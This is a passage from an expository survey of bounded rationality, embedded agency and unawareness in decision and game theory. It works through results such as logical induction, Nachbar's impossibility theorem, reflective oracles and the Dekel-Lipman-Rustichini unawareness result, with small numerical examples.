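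U(M) = Σ P(s) · u(s, M(s), C(M, s)),

where M(s) is the action that the program returns in state s, and C(M, s) is its complexity in that state. This is the usual formula for expected utility with the complexity added.

In one example, a player gets a random odd number of 31 digits and has to say whether it is prime. The payoff is 2 for a right answer, -1,000 for a wrong one, and 1 for passing. Only very short computations leave the payoff unchanged. Testing the number takes longer and reduces the payoff by 2.

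| What the player does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Tests the number and gives the right answer | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Passes | 1 |
| Says "not prime" without testing | about −27 |

About 2.9 per cent of odd numbers of this size are prime, so the last figure, the expected payoff from the guess, is 0.971 × 2 − 0.029 × 1,000. The player should pass. In ordinary game theory, which ignores the effort of computing, she should test the number however long it is.

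An agent can also stop thinking partway through. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, describe someone who can read signals about a hidden digit before guessing whether it is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. In a version with invented numbers, each signal is right with probability 0.7, reading one lowers her payoff by 0.03, and a right guess adds 1. She goes with the majority of the signals she has read.

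| Signals read | Chance of a right guess | Cost of reading | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.03 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.09 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.15 | 0.687 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.21 | 0.664 |

If she has to decide in advance how many signals to read, she should read three and ignore the rest. Reading more would improve her guess, but not enough to justify the effort. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to early evidence, and Halpern and Pass suggest that the small effort of taking in information is enough to explain this.

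Limits on computing power also affect what information is worth. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and she has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Her chance of opening the safe is one in 2²⁰, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If someone tells her the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations remain and she is certain to succeed, so the hint is worth almost the full million. The usual measure of the value of information gives zero, because the hint does not change her probabilities for what the secret is.

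Accounting for computation changes some familiar results about games with several players. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium normally has both players choosing at random. Halpern and Pass show that there is no equilibrium if the extra computation needed to choose at random slightly lowers a player's payoff. A player who randomizes can always do better by switching to the best fixed reply, and any fixed move loses to another.

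They also consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get −3 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets −5. When both players know the number of rounds, backward induction implies that they defect every time, though people in experiments often cooperate. The result can change if using memory reduces a player's payoff. A player using *tit for tat* cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, which takes no memory if the game displays that move. Without a penalty for memory, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires keeping count. If there are 20 rounds and each is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, the gain is about 2 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.24. A memory penalty of 0.25 is larger than this gain, so tit for tat becomes an equilibrium.

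If a modeller can freely choose how much the effort of using a strategy lowers a player's payoff, any computable strategy can come out as best. Halpern and Pass admit this, and reply that people do stick with strategies they know are not optimal because switching takes effort. That shows that effort matters, but not that a modeller has given it the right weight. Their proposed experiment is more helpful. It would show players a counter with the number of rounds left. If the effort of keeping count explains cooperation, players who can see the counter should defect more at the end.

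### Deciding how long to think

In Halpern and Pass's model, running a program lowers a player's utility, but finding out which program is best does not. They suggest that this suits experienced players, who already know how the programs behave. A beginner has to work it out. In the example with the signals, suppose that calculating the table lowers the agent's utility by 0.05. Reading three signals instead of one gains her only 0.024, so she would have done better to read one signal and guess. But she needs the table to see that. She could first consider whether the table is worth calculating, but that also takes time, and she could ask whether it is time well spent.

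Choosing how long to deliberate is thus itself a decision problem, as is choosing how long to deliberate about that, and so on. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) lists this regress among such paradoxes. The regress is also a problem for modellers. If a modeller assumes that an agent cannot find the best action but does find the best procedure for choosing one, the agent seems to have solved a harder problem than the one it could not solve.

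Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, accepts that moving up a level does not help, since the same complaint applies to the procedure for choosing a procedure. He instead continues the regress past every finite level and shows that, on the right interpretation, the result describes all the agent's options as the agent perceives them, including every way of refining its perceptions. "Think for another minute" and "consider whether to think for another minute" are then options alongside "act now". Because the description leaves out no decision, the agent must choose what it perceives as best. A modeller can therefore assume optimal choice without contradiction, as long as "optimal" refers to the options as the agent sees them.

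This deals with the inconsistency in the model, but it does not give an agent a rule for when to stop, since no real agent can survey an infinite hierarchy, and what the agent perceives as best may be a poor choice. Halpern and Pass sketch something closer to what people do. A player starts with a few programs that he understands, one of which is "think". Running "think" may add a program to the list or improve his estimate of how well one of them works, and he stops when he believes he has enough good alternatives. They compare him to a chess player looking for interesting lines of play. Limited computing power here resembles unawareness, because the player's list of options grows as he thinks.

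### Seeing only part of the tree

Chess players usually look a few moves ahead and judge the positions they can see, rather than calculating to the end of the game. *Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) gives an example in which Black, looking two moves ahead and counting material, rushes a pawn forward to turn it into a queen. White brings up the king, Black gets the queen, and White checkmates with a pawn.

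Grossi and Turrini's model adds to a game tree a *sight function*, which assigns to each point a finite set of continuations that the player who moves there can see. Each player also has a ranked list of criteria for judging positions, including unfinished ones. In chess, Black's list might be checkmate, then a draw, then an advantage in material. The player to move treats the visible part of the tree as if it were the whole game, solves it by backward induction using these criteria, and makes the first move of the solution. Whoever moves next does the same with a new view. Since each view is finite, backward induction always gives an answer, and Grossi and Turrini use this to prove that every game with short sight has an equilibrium in their sense.

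Suppose that A can see only one move ahead in the down/across game. A sees that "down" ends the game with a payoff of 1 and that "across" leads to an unfinished position. If A ranks a sure gain above an unfinished game, it plays "down" and both players get 1. If A's experience is that unfinished games tend to turn out well, it plays "across". B can see both endings and then plays "down", so A gets 2 and B gets 3. The outcome depends on A's criterion for ranking unfinished games, and the model does not explain where a good criterion comes from.

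The model also requires each player to know everyone's criteria and to assume that its opponents can see at least as much of the visible part as it can. A strong chess player who expects a beginner to miss a threat does not fit this last assumption, which Grossi and Turrini want to relax in later work.

Games with short sight are provably a special case of Halpern and Rêgo's most general games with unaware players, in which each player may have a false belief about what the game is. In the translation, a short-sighted player believes that the game ends where the player's view ends. That is an odd belief to attribute to a chess player, who knows that the game goes on. A different model could put a placeholder move at the edge of the player's view to represent whatever comes next.

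### What to require instead of omniscience

If a bounded agent's probabilities for mathematical sentences need not obey the usual laws, some other standard has to separate sensible probabilities from silly ones. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.5 means that the agent will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Each day a slow but reliable process proves some more sentences, and the agent revises its prices. The requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from the agent while risking only a limited amount. ("Efficiently" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of the day.)

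Consider sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", for digits so far out that nobody has computed them. Suppose that no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance. If the agent kept pricing shares in these sentences at 12 cents, a trader could keep selling them to it. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would make an average of about 2 cents a share, with no limit on the total profit. To meet the requirement, the agent's prices must approach 10 cents. If an efficient strategy could exploit a pattern, the agent has to learn that pattern, often long before it could prove the individual sentences.

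The agent's probabilities may be inconsistent on any given day, but they must obey the laws of probability in the limit. For example, if p implies q, the limiting probability of p must be no higher than that of q. The agent therefore approaches omniscience without ever reaching it. This requirement is much more reasonable, but it guarantees little about how good the agent's beliefs are by a particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the requirement, though it is far too slow for practical use.

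Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer set a standard for choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decision problems. In each, it picks an option and estimates the reward, and in the long run its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. The agent must also consider *hypotheses*, which are efficiently computable rules that each output a recommended option and a promised reward. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, the agent must keep testing it by sometimes following its recommendations. It can reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised ones.

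Suppose an agent can choose each day between a certain 5 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some late digit of π is a 7. An agent that always takes the 5 cents does not meet the standard. Suppose one hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts that it will pay at least 9 cents on average. When the agent tests this hypothesis, the bet pays about 10 cents on average, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must come to expect at least 9 cents from its choices. It can get that much only by betting on most days. The agent doesn't need to compute the digit or assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic.

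Endless testing is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the same kind of choice keeps coming back, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom. The theory also takes the options in each problem as given, so an agent can meet the theory's standard without thinking of an action the modeller left out.

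## Can an agent have a complete model of itself and its rivals?

Some gaps in an agent's knowledge would remain even if thinking took no time or effort. An agent is part of the world it tries to understand, and that world may contain rivals who are trying to understand the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of these problems, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, affects it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. Emmy tries to model the real world, which she lives in. Her head is a small part of that world, so it has no room for a complete model, which would have to include every detail of her head.

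This argument from size applies to any agent inside its world, but it doesn't show that the agent can't hold a complete description of that world. A short description can cover a large world, and a program can even print its own complete text. Demski and Garrabrant allow that Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe. She would then have the right hypothesis but be unable to work out most of what follows from it.

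### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list with a probability above zero. It is the learner's version of the assumption that an agent has every possibility in mind.

Suppose an agent thinks that a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and starts with a probability of ½ for each. The coin is actually fair, but the agent never considers that possibility. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. When heads are ahead by 10, the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. When tails are ahead by 10, it is just as sure that the coin favours tails. A fair coin will keep producing leads of 10 in both directions, so the agent will keep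 switching between these beliefs for ever.

Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of oscillation among the things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's probabilities may also fail to match the frequencies of events, its estimates of averages may be far off, and it may misidentify causes. On a standard measure of accuracy, the agent's predictions are still never much worse in total than those of the best hypothesis on its list, but this guarantee is of little use if that hypothesis predicts badly.

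A modeller can fix the coin example by adding a fair coin to the list, but this may not work when the world reacts to the agent's beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at her map and build the road somewhere else. Whatever map she draws will be wrong. Rivals in a game can likewise work out what an agent expects them to do and do something else.

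### Rivals who learn about each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which rivals do learn to predict one another, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players repeat the same game forever and see each other's moves. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using and chooses the best strategy given these beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player gives the others' actual strategies some probability, however small (a *grain of truth*), the players learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. A small probability is enough because hypotheses that keep making different predictions from the true one become less probable relative to it.

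*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the condition is easy to meet. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each expects the other either to cooperate until some round and then defect forever, or to cooperate forever. Under every one of these strategies, a player also defects forever once anyone has defected. If a player is sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, its best reply is to start in round 9, which is another strategy of the same kind. Best replies are always among these strategies, so to meet the condition the players only have to give each of them some probability.

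Even then, they learn only about what actually happens, so if A always plays "down" in the down/across game, A learns nothing about B's moves.

In many other games, the best replies are not on the list. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this creates a conflict between predicting well and choosing well. The 1996 working-paper version gives an example using *matching pennies*, in which A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player gives some probability to just three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and tossing the coin every time. Either player could learn to predict any of these, but each player's best reply is not among the three, because it uses what the player learns in the first round. A does best to match whatever B showed in that round from then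 on, and B does best to show the opposite of whatever A showed.

Suppose both show heads in the first round. From the second round on, A shows heads, B shows tails, and A loses every time. A has seen one head followed by nothing but tails, which rules out both "always heads" and "always tails". The only hypothesis left is that B is tossing the coin, and A must hold to it even after 20 tails in a row, which a fair coin would produce less than once in a million tries. Against a tossed coin, heads does as well as tails, so A keeps showing heads.

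Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing plans to the list can make it necessary to add more. If B adds A's actual strategy to its list, B's beliefs change, and B's best strategy may change too. If it does, A has to add B's new strategy, which may change A's best strategy, and so on. The process ends only if they reach a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it.

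Nachbar proved that no list of a certain natural kind, which he calls *neutral*, can do this in matching pennies. Roughly, a neutral list follows the same rule for both players, ignores the payoffs, and includes simple variants of its strategies, such as one with heads and tails swapped. It must also contain strategies that involve no randomness. Suppose A plays one of these. Because the list is neutral, the strategies A considers for B include one that beats A's in every round. If A could learn to predict that strategy, A would start matching B's coin and stop losing, so A's original strategy was not the best one available. A therefore cannot both learn to predict every strategy on the list and have a best strategy that is on it.

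The result covers many games besides matching pennies, in some cases only if the players are impatient enough. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) later generalised it. The result still concerns broad, even-handed lists of strategies, and players can avoid it if their beliefs fit together from the start, but we must then explain how those beliefs came to fit before play began. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman 2022) offers a partial solution, which requires players to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, they can learn to play an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices.

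A simpler argument in Nachbar's working paper applies to every agent, however much it knows or can compute. For any rule that predicts whether a rival will go left or right, there is a possible rival who goes left whenever the rule gives "left" a probability of ½ or less, and goes right otherwise. Against this rival, the rule's probability is off by at least ½ in every round. So no prediction rule works against all possible rivals, although a particular agent may never meet one who defeats its rule.

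### Rivals whose payoffs are unknown

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume nothing about what is on the players' lists, or even that the players are Bayesian. In their version of matching pennies, B buys A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. A buys B a Coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes.

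We first assume that the players care only about the current round. If A is sure to show heads and B predicts well, B foresees this and shows tails. But then A, who also predicts well, would have shown tails. Any other pair of definite choices leads to the same problem, so if both players predict well, at least one must be choosing at random. A rational player does that only if it values both actions equally.

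To see how unlikely this is, suppose, using invented values, that B values the coke at 4 and the chips at 2, and that a cone costs B 2 and a shake costs 3. Let p be the probability B assigns to A showing heads.

- Showing heads is worth −2p + 2(1 − p) to B.
- Showing tails is worth 4p − 3(1 − p) to B.

The two are equal only if p is exactly 5/11. B's prediction depends on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences of moves, so B could have arrived at no more than about a million different predictions. The required value of p depends on B's tastes, which could have put it anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that any of those predictions matches it exactly is zero. At least one player is therefore predicting badly in every round.

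Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future. Their result covers two-player games that are close to zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. If the payoffs vary by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. This holds for every learning rule that uses only the players' observed actions.

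The limit is broad, but it relies on perfect rationality, meaning that a player must take the better action however small the advantage. It also concerns the players' predictions of each other. An outside observer may see both players show heads about as often as they would in equilibrium, even though neither can predict the other's next move.

### Predicting one's own choice

An agent might also want to predict its own next action, which is part of the world. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, hold that an agent can't predict an act while it is still deciding whether to do it. One argument for this uses bets. Suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth 10 cents more to her. Someone offers her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if she orders coffee. She buys the ticket and orders coffee. Normally, the price she is willing to pay would measure how likely she thinks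 she is to order coffee, but here it doesn't, because she can make the ticket win. On this view, she has no probability for her order until she has made up her mind.

The argument shows only that bets are a poor way to measure an agent's beliefs about its own choices. The agent may still have those beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill knows she will take the $10. It is even harder to argue that the ideal agents of standard theory don't know what they will choose, because a logically omniscient agent that knows its own program also knows what the program will do.

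This knowledge causes trouble when the agent compares its options. One common way to evaluate an act is to use the probability of each outcome given that act, which is

P(outcome given act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $5, then P(act) is 0 for that option, and applying the formula means dividing zero by zero.

Proofs lead to a stranger result, which Demski and Garrabrant call the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that wants only money can take $5 or $10, and it receives whatever it takes. It knows these rules and its own program. The program searches for a proof that taking the $5 gets it one amount and taking the $10 gets it a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. No such proof should exist, since $10 is more than $5. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes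 the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this by reasoning about its own program.
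4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. So S does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

None of these steps contains a mistake. The agent has both options in mind and knows all the facts about them, yet it does worse than an agent that knows less about itself. Further thought does not help, and because the agent never takes the $10, experience does not correct it either.

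The result depends on the agent being a program that chooses by proving "if" sentences about its own actions, so it does not apply to every agent that knows itself. A modeller outside the world can treat the payoff as a function of the action, put in 10, and get 10 back. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this is easy, but argue that an agent inside the world can't observe such a function because it only ever performs one of the actions.

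### Keeping the agent uncertain about itself

Hardware sometimes fails, so no real agent can be certain what it will do. This small doubt makes the division possible, but the answer may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe a robot that always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged robot would probably come to harm. The robot therefore concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left.

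*Forced exploration* makes the agent try every action now and then. If it takes the bill it thinks is worse in one round out of 100, it will eventually see that the $10 pays more. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Once it has learned to take the $10, exploring costs an average of 5 cents a round.

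Random experiments have a less obvious drawback, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's program. If the applicant steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may see little point in punishing a one-off. An applicant whose program regularly chooses theft would not get the job. The results of stealing at random therefore mislead the agent about what would happen if it stole as a policy.

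Another approach is to limit what the agent can prove. The modeller could give it a proof system too weak to settle its next choice, and add the choice as a new axiom once the agent has made it. The agent can then compare its options without contradiction, but it can't prove in advance what it will choose. A rival with a stronger system may be able to prove it. Limiting only the length of proofs is unreliable, because when the world is hard to predict, an informative proof about an action's results may be long, while a misleading proof like the one above can still be short.

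### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles deal with self-prediction and rivalry together. An *oracle*, in the theory of computing, is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer can't always answer for itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective* oracles in 2015. A program can ask one whether a given program, possibly itself, has a probability greater than p of producing a certain output. The oracle says yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (For programs that might never produce an output, the oracle fills in the missing probability.)

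Wyeth and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print "a", and then does the opposite. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always print "b" after a yes and "a" after a no. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program prints "a" with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The contrarian rival in Nachbar's argument does not fit into this scheme, because it has to know for certain whether a prediction is above ½, and the oracle does not reveal this when the prediction is exactly ½.

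With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues build a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to all reasonable beliefs about that set. Bayesian players who use it come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. A version of the result covers players who don't know which game they are playing, if they sometimes act on a hypothesis picked at random according to its current probability.

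This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results. The set may lack the non-random versions of the players' best strategies, which a neutral list in Nachbar's sense must include. Wyeth and colleagues also assume computable payoffs. Foster and Young's theorem allows exceptions that have zero probability, and computable payoffs qualify because only countably many numbers are computable, so a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them.

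No computer can be a reflective oracle, but for at least one such oracle, a computer can produce guesses that get ever closer to the right answers. No one can tell how close the guesses are at a given moment. The players must all consult the same oracle, and Demski and Garrabrant add that the players need unlimited computing power, which makes them logically omniscient. Mutual knowledge is possible under these conditions, but no real agent could come close to meeting them.

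### Universal agents that include themselves

Recent work applies these ideas to AIXI, an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI assigns some probability to every computable environment, giving more to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains another AIXI.

The most direct repair is to let AIXI treat its own actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that this can fail in a trivial environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will equal the action it has just taken. An adversary has to choose these uncomputable sequences, and nobody knows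 whether the agent would ever produce one by itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes the problem in every deterministic environment. The failure therefore comes from one formal set-up and need not affect agents in general. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, but they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how the model would apply to an agent that improves itself.

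Meulemans and colleagues go further and make each hypothesis a complete universe that includes the agent. The agent can then treat its own choices as evidence about similar agents. Suppose it plays one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it compares 3 for cooperating with −3 for defecting, and cooperates. Under standard game theory, it should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which choice is right, and a better self-model does not settle the dispute.

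To make such agents consistent, Meulemans and colleagues introduce a new oracle that answers questions about the predictions of a single universal predictor. That predictor considers universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Unlike a reflective oracle, it ignores programs that get stuck instead of assigning them outputs. The trade-off is that an agent can ask the oracle only a limited number of questions before each action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. All the agents must also share the same starting probabilities over universes. This common starting point, supplied by the modeller, lets them model one another, much as common knowledge of a game tree gives every player the same list of moves.

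## Why not treat an unforeseen action as a very unlikely one?

The simplest proposal for modelling a player who has overlooked a move needs no new formal tools. It keeps one list of possibilities for everyone and has the unaware player give the overlooked ones a probability of zero. In the down/across game, the tree would include B's "down", but A would be certain that B will not play it. A would therefore stop the game, just as it does when it has never thought of B's move. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper quotes a referee who called it folk wisdom that unawareness is often "nothing but another name for 0-probability belief".

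Evidence can raise a tiny probability, whereas Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so a tiny one might seem safer. But it gives the agent reasons to act that an unaware agent does not have. Suppose A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B will reply to "across" with "down". A still stops the game, but it would pay up to 0.01 to learn B's reply before choosing, since there is a 1 per cent chance that this would raise its payoff from 1 to 2. If B's "down" gave A 200 instead of 2, A would play "across", which would be worth 0.01 × 200 = 2 on average, compared with 1 for stopping. If A had never thought of "down", it would pay nothing to find out about it and would stop the game however large the prize.

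Zero avoids both of these problems. It has a different one, which is that certainty that something won't happen is itself a belief.

### A test with three contracts

Schipper imagines someone buying a firm that might face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can choose among three long contracts that differ only in their terms for a lawsuit. The amounts in the table are invented, and a lawsuit costs 20.

| Contract | Buyer's payoff if there is a lawsuit | Buyer's payoff if there is none |
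|---|---|---|
| 1: the buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit | −20 | 0 |
| 2: the seller bears the cost | 0 | 0 |
| 3: the seller bears the cost, but the buyer pays the seller 5 if there is no lawsuit | 0 | −5 |

If the buyer gives the lawsuit a probability of p, contracts 1, 2 and 3 are worth −20p, 0 and −5(1 − p) to her. If she is certain that there will be no lawsuit, she is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3, which would cost her 5. A buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit, and who misses the relevant clauses, will see three identical contracts and be indifferent between them all. No probability can represent this indifference, because p would have to be 0 for contracts 1 and 2 to be worth the same, and 1 for contracts 2 and 3 to be worth the same.

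An event is *null* for an agent if changing what the agent gets in that event never affects its choices. Schipper proves, under standard conditions on preferences, that an agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null. If the agent merely assigns the event zero probability, the event is null but its negation is not. No probability measure can make both null, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

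The test works only if the buyer does not notice what the clauses say, because reading contract 3 carefully would show her that there could be a lawsuit. Schipper accepts that choices reveal very little about unawareness when the description of an option can make people aware of what they had missed. The test is therefore better at showing how the two states of mind differ than at identifying which one a particular buyer is in.

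### The 1998 impossibility result

A defender of the single list could give up on zero probabilities and treat unawareness as a special kind of ignorance. Someone who is uncertain whether it will rain knows that she doesn't know, whereas an unaware agent perhaps doesn't know that it doesn't know.

Some economists tried to model unawareness this way. In one example, a dog barks if a human intruder comes at night, and a cat howls if a strange dog comes. If Dr Watson hears either, he knows who came. On a quiet night he could conclude that nobody came, but he fails to notice the silence and still considers all three cases possible. He doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because in one of the cases he considers possible, there is an intruder and he knows it.

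Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this approach can't work. Let Ω be the full list of states, and let an event be any set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬E contains every state outside E, and ∅ is the event that contains no states. The simplest version of the result uses four conditions:

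- *Plausibility*, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E): an agent that is unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that it does not know.
- *KU-introspection*, KU(E) = ∅: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. (It may still know that there is something it hasn't thought of.)
- *AU-reflection*, U(E) ⊆ UU(E): an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
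- *Necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω: an agent always knows whatever is true in every state.

Now let E be the event that B can play "down", and suppose that A is unaware of E in some state.

1. By AU-reflection, A is also unaware of the event U(E), so U(E) ⊆ UU(E).
2. Plausibility applies to every event, including U(E). A therefore does not know that it does not know U(E), which gives UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E).
3. By KU-introspection, KU(E) is empty, so ¬KU(E) contains every state and is the same event as Ω.
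4. Replacing ¬KU(E) with Ω in line 2 gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Wherever A is unaware of E, it fails to know Ω.
5. By necessitation, A knows Ω in every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) must then be empty too, and there is no state in which A is unaware of E.

The argument works for any event, so A is aware of everything. Watson's case violates AU-reflection. The event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" contains only the quiet night. Watson always knows that he does not know that the night is quiet, so he counts as aware of being unaware of a human intruder.

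Necessitation is the obvious condition to question, since it requires the agent to understand the whole list. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent's knowledge violates it anyway, and proposes a revised version that allows unawareness on a single list. Dekel and colleagues also give a three-state example in which, without necessitation, the agent is unaware of some events. But they add a milder requirement, that an agent who is aware of something knows the trivial truths about it. Someone who has thought about rain surely knows that it either will or will not rain. On a single list, this is the same event as "there either will or will not be a lawsuit", because both are true in every state. If she has never thought of a lawsuit, line 4 implies that she does not know this event, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, an agent who is unaware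 of anything must be unaware of everything and know nothing. Anyone who drops necessitation must therefore also reject the milder requirement or one of the other three conditions.

### Several lists of states

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that every sentence is either true or false in each state. The second is that if two sentences are true in the same states, an agent who knows one also knows the other. Awareness sets, which Fagin and Halpern used to separate explicit from implicit knowledge, avoid the second assumption because they contain sentences instead of events. Dekel and colleagues think dropping the first is at least as natural. In a standard model, a state serves as both the modeller's and the agent's description of how the world might be, but an unaware agent's description should be less complete.

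Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, made this idea work for several agents by replacing the single list with a family of lists, or *state spaces*, some richer than others. Their main example, which needs four spaces, is the share sale mentioned earlier, in which only the owner has thought of the lawsuit and only the buyer has thought of the innovation. Each also knows that the event they have thought of has not occurred to the other.

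| What the states describe | States, with the value of a share | Whose view this is |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | both ($100), lawsuit only ($80), innovation only ($120), neither ($100) | The modeller's |
| Lawsuit | lawsuit ($80), no lawsuit ($100) | The owner's |
| Innovation | innovation ($120), no innovation ($100) | The buyer's |
| Neither | a single state ($100) | The view that each attributes to the other |

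Each state in a richer space corresponds to a single, less detailed state in each poorer space. The modeller's state "lawsuit only" becomes "lawsuit" in the owner's space and "no innovation" in the buyer's.

An event can therefore contain states from more than one space. "There is a lawsuit" contains the owner's state "lawsuit" and the two states with a lawsuit in the modeller's space. Its negation contains the owner's "no lawsuit" and the modeller's other two states. The buyer's states belong to neither event, so she does not know that there is a lawsuit and does not know that she does not know, which is how this model defines being unaware of it.

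Heifetz and colleagues prove that versions of all four conditions hold in their model. The contradiction disappears because line 3 of the proof no longer produces the full list of states. KU(E) is still an impossible event, but its negation contains only the states that describe E. When E is the lawsuit, the proof shows only that the buyer does not know that "there either is or is not a lawsuit", which is correct, since she has never thought about lawsuits. She can still know that "there either is or is not an innovation", because that is a different event in this model.

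Suppose the buyer offers $100 a share. The owner thinks a share is worth either $80 or $100, so he is glad to sell. The buyer thinks it is worth either $100 or $120, so she is glad to buy. Each believes that the other thinks a share is worth exactly $100 and has nothing to lose from the sale. Meier and Schipper note that in this kind of example, each side can be certain that the other is willing to trade, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

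Standard theory rules out such a trade under quite general conditions, because a buyer should be suspicious of an owner who is eager to sell. Here the buyer thinks the owner has no reason to be eager. She might become suspicious if she thought there could be something she hadn't thought of.

The price could be different if the model used a single list and the owner gave the innovation zero probability. Suppose the buyer gives it a probability of ½, so that she would pay up to $110. If everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, the owner knows what the buyer believes and can ask for nearly $110. An owner who is unaware of the innovation has no idea that anyone would pay more than $100.

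### Can one list still do the job?

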